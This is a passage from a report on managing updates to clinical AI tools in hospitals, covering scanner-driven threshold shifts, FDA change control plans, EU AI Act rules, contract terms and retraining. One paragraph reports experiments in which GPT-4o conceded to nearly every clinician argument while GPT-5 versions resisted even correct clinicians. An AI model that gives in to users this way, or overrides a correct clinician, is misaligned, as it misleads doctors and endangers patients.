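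| Language model replaced by its supplier | Habits of wording, checking and arguing may stop working | An assistant that used to give in to the doctor now resists her |

A new scanner or data feed is the easiest of these changes to overlook, because the AI supplier may not be involved. *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance* reports a test of an AI system on images from routine breast screening. At the preset threshold, the system would have recalled 48.3% of women for further tests, compared with 5.0% in the screening service itself. Adjusting the threshold to local data reduced this to 13.0%. Recall rates also roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment, so each version of that software needed its own threshold.

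These figures cover only the AI's decisions, so they do not show how radiologists would have reacted. If a scanner upgrade raised the embolism tool's false flags from 40 to 120 per 1,000 scans, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 82% to 60%. The first remedy would be to reset the tool's threshold. Radiologists would need a warning until someone had done so, but retraining them to adapt to the fault would be a mistake.

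When the language model in a clinical system is replaced, the new one can behave in the opposite way to what clinicians learned to expect. In the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o gave in to nearly every argument, whereas versions of GPT-5 that reasoned first usually resisted, even when the simulated clinician was right. Because the product's name and screen could stay the same, a doctor who had learned that her assistant gives in too easily might take the new model's resistance as good evidence that she was wrong.

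### Planned changes under FDA guidance

In the United States, a supplier can get a series of updates authorised in advance. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A plan describes the intended changes, how the supplier will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the supplier can make those changes without a new application for each. Some changes still require a new submission, including significant changes outside the plan (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

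The FDA recommends that the labelling mention the plan and warn that updates may change the device's performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe what the supplier changed, how the device now performs, and how users will learn of the update, for example through new instructions or a version history. The plan should explain how the supplier will tell users about differences in performance or inputs and, if appropriate, provide new training. These are recommendations, but the FDA can require labelling that a device needs for safe use.

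The phrase "if appropriate" leaves much for a hospital to interpret. Under the guidance, suppliers should also compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Two versions can perform equally well but make different mistakes, so the hospital should also ask for the number of new errors.

Healthcare Dive describes one of the FDA's examples, an intensive care alarm that the supplier retrains to raise fewer false alarms without missing more patients. Users should be told about an update even when it only improves the system, as this one does. Suppose a unit has 100 alarms a week, of which 30 are true, and the update cuts the false ones from 70 to 20. The share of true alarms rises from 30% to 60%, so a nurse who has sensibly learned to finish another task before responding should now respond sooner.

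### Planned and substantial changes under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification, even if only its current user will keep using it (European Commission, *Article 43*). If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the supplier determined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The Act's definition covers only changes "not foreseen or planned" in that assessment (artificialintelligenceact.eu), so a planned release of a model that does not learn in use probably does not need a new assessment either.

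According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, an AI system needs a new assessment if a change may affect its compliance with the Act, such as a new operating system or software architecture, or if its intended purpose changes. This is a poor guide to when clinicians need retraining. A new operating system could require a new assessment but make no difference to a radiologist, while a planned retraining of the AI system that adds 25 errors might not require one. Article 13 requires suppliers to list planned changes in the instructions for use, which gives the hospital a chance to prepare.

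Hospitals that adjust a system themselves may also become its new provider under the AI Act. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), considers when this happens and argues that the limits need clarifying. Choosing a threshold within the range that the supplier's instructions allow is hardly an unforeseen change, but retraining the model on local scans might be.

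A large update could also end an older product's exemption from the Act, which would require the hospital to assign trained overseers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such an update, according to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site.

The same text requires the supplier of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company whose AI model it uses in that system. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply. This should help the supplier learn when a language model has been replaced, but the hospital is not a party to the agreement. The rule also does not apply to many AI scribes, because they are not high-risk systems.

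### What a contract can add

Neither set of rules gives a hospital the right to test an update before it arrives or to refuse it. A purchase contract can. The most useful terms are probably these:

- Thirty days' notice of every update, except urgent security fixes.
- Both versions' results on the same cases, with the number of new errors by patient group and some example images.
- Access to the new version in a test environment, so that the hospital can try it on its own old scans.
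- The right to postpone an update, and to go back to the previous version for three months after it.
- For products built on a language model, the model's name and version, and no replacement without notice.

Suppliers can fairly object to the right to postpone updates, because each old version needs maintenance and security fixes, and a company with hundreds of customers cannot keep dozens of versions running. A time limit on postponement meets most of this objection, since the hospital needs only enough time to test the update and train its staff.

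### Deciding how much retraining an update needs

The hospital should first run both versions on the same past scans with known answers. Choosing 100 scans with clots and 100 without is better than taking 200 consecutive scans. In the example, the new version misses 9 clots that the old one found among 200 scans with clots. A set of 100 such scans has a 1% chance of including none of these new misses, compared with 16% for 200 consecutive scans. The supplier should not have trained either version on the test scans.

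Three questions then settle the response. The hospital takes them in order and stops at the first "yes".

1. **Does the update change the task?** The task changes if advice appears at a different moment, if the tool covers new patients, or if the clinician has to do something she did not do before. Users then need full onboarding and a new readiness test.
2. **Are there new errors that users could learn to recognise, or does an output now mean something very different?** If so, they need a short retraining session with changed cases, meaning cases that the two versions answer differently.
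3. **Has the meaning of an output changed slightly, or has an old weakness shrunk?** A notice is enough.

If all three answers are "no", the hospital records the new version and tells nobody. For the second question, the hospital has to decide in advance what "very different" means. A change of more than ten percentage points in the share of flags that are correct is a reasonable starting point, but no study supports a particular figure.

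| Update to the embolism tool | What the comparison shows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Faster servers | Identical answers | No notice |
| Slightly fewer false flags | 86% of flags right instead of 82%, no new errors | Notice |
| New model | 25 new errors, including 9 missed clots on scans with faint dye | Short retraining |
| Lower threshold | 66% of flags right instead of 82% | Short retraining |
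| Flag shown before the radiologist's own reading | Identical answers, but a different task | Full onboarding and retest |
| Extension to cancer check-ups | 27% of flags right in the new group | Full onboarding and retest |

A replacement language model belongs in the last category until someone has tested it. A language model's answers to the same question vary, so the hospital should put each test question to both the old and new models several times.

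New errors without a visible pattern are harder to train for, because trainers can't tell clinicians where to expect them. The hospital can tell users the new error rate, change the display, or refuse the update.

The clinical safety officer is a natural choice to lead the decision, with a radiologist who uses the tool and whoever ran the comparison. The supplier should provide evidence but not choose the response, because it does not know what this hospital taught its staff and has a commercial reason to describe every update as minor. An IT department that installs updates automatically needs instructions to wait for the decision.

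A short session could use eight cases and take about half an hour. Three might be clots on faint scans that the new model misses, two might be clots after lung surgery that it now finds, and one might be a blurred scan on which it still fails. The last two would be ordinary scans that both versions read correctly. Radiologists should record their own decision before seeing the old and new answers side by side. The hospital can require this session for login, as it did the first course, so that someone returning from leave does not use the new version untrained.

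### Withdrawing old lessons

Radiologists will not necessarily drop an old rule because they have learned a new one. The hospital has to explicitly withdraw the old rule, explain why, and remove the old guide from the software and the shared drive. Each guide should state which version of the AI system it applies to. Otherwise a temporary doctor may find an outdated guide and follow it.

A hospital should require stronger evidence to withdraw a warning than to add one. Suppose the new version finds all 20 clots in the test scans taken after lung surgery, where the old one found 10. Its true miss rate in this group could still be as high as about 14%, nearly twice its overall rate of 7.5%. Radiologists may overlook clots if the hospital withdraws the warning too soon, whereas keeping it too long takes some extra time on these scans. The hospital could therefore tell radiologists that the tool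 has improved but still instruct them to search these scans again until it has tested the new version on more of them.

### Notices that people read

Clinicians could easily start to ignore all update notices if they are told about every change, even though that seems the safest policy. A clinician who uses four AI products with monthly updates would receive 48 notices a year. There was a similar worry about red alerts at Penda Health. It is unknown how many notices are too many.

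Telling users nothing about an update also causes problems, because a radiologist who notices odd behaviour is less likely to report it without knowing that the version changed last week. The hospital can avoid most of this by showing the version number on the screen, with a link to a list of changes, and sending a notice only when users should do something differently.

A notice that only announces an update may do harm. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites a study in which telling users about an update helped repair their trust after failures. Clinicians who regain trust in a system without learning where it now fails may rely on it too much. A useful notice for the embolism tool might read: "Version 3 often misses clots on scans with faint dye. Search those scans as if the tool were off. Continue to search scans again if the patient has had lung surgery."

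### Delaying or reversing an update

A hospital should delay an update if the supplier cannot show how the two versions differ, if the new errors would badly harm the patients affected, or if too few staff can train before it starts. During the delay, patients go without the better version. In a department with 1,000 scans a year, the old embolism tool misses 20 clots a year and the new one 15, so waiting a month means about 0.4 additional misses by the tool. That risk is small enough to accept so that the radiologists can train first. If the update corrects a dangerous fault or closes a security hole, the hospital should instead install it at once and warn users the same day.

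The conditions for returning to the old version should also be set before the update starts. The new version should flag a suspected clot on about 43 of its first 200 scans, though the number would usually vary between 32 and 54 by chance. A number outside that range is a reason to stop and investigate. So is a run of faint scans on which radiologists overlook the clots that the tool missed, because it means their retraining has not worked.

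Returning to an earlier version of the system is also an update. Radiologists who have just learned to watch for faint dye would again be using a tool that misses half the clots in patients who have had lung surgery, and they need to be told on the day the earlier version returns.
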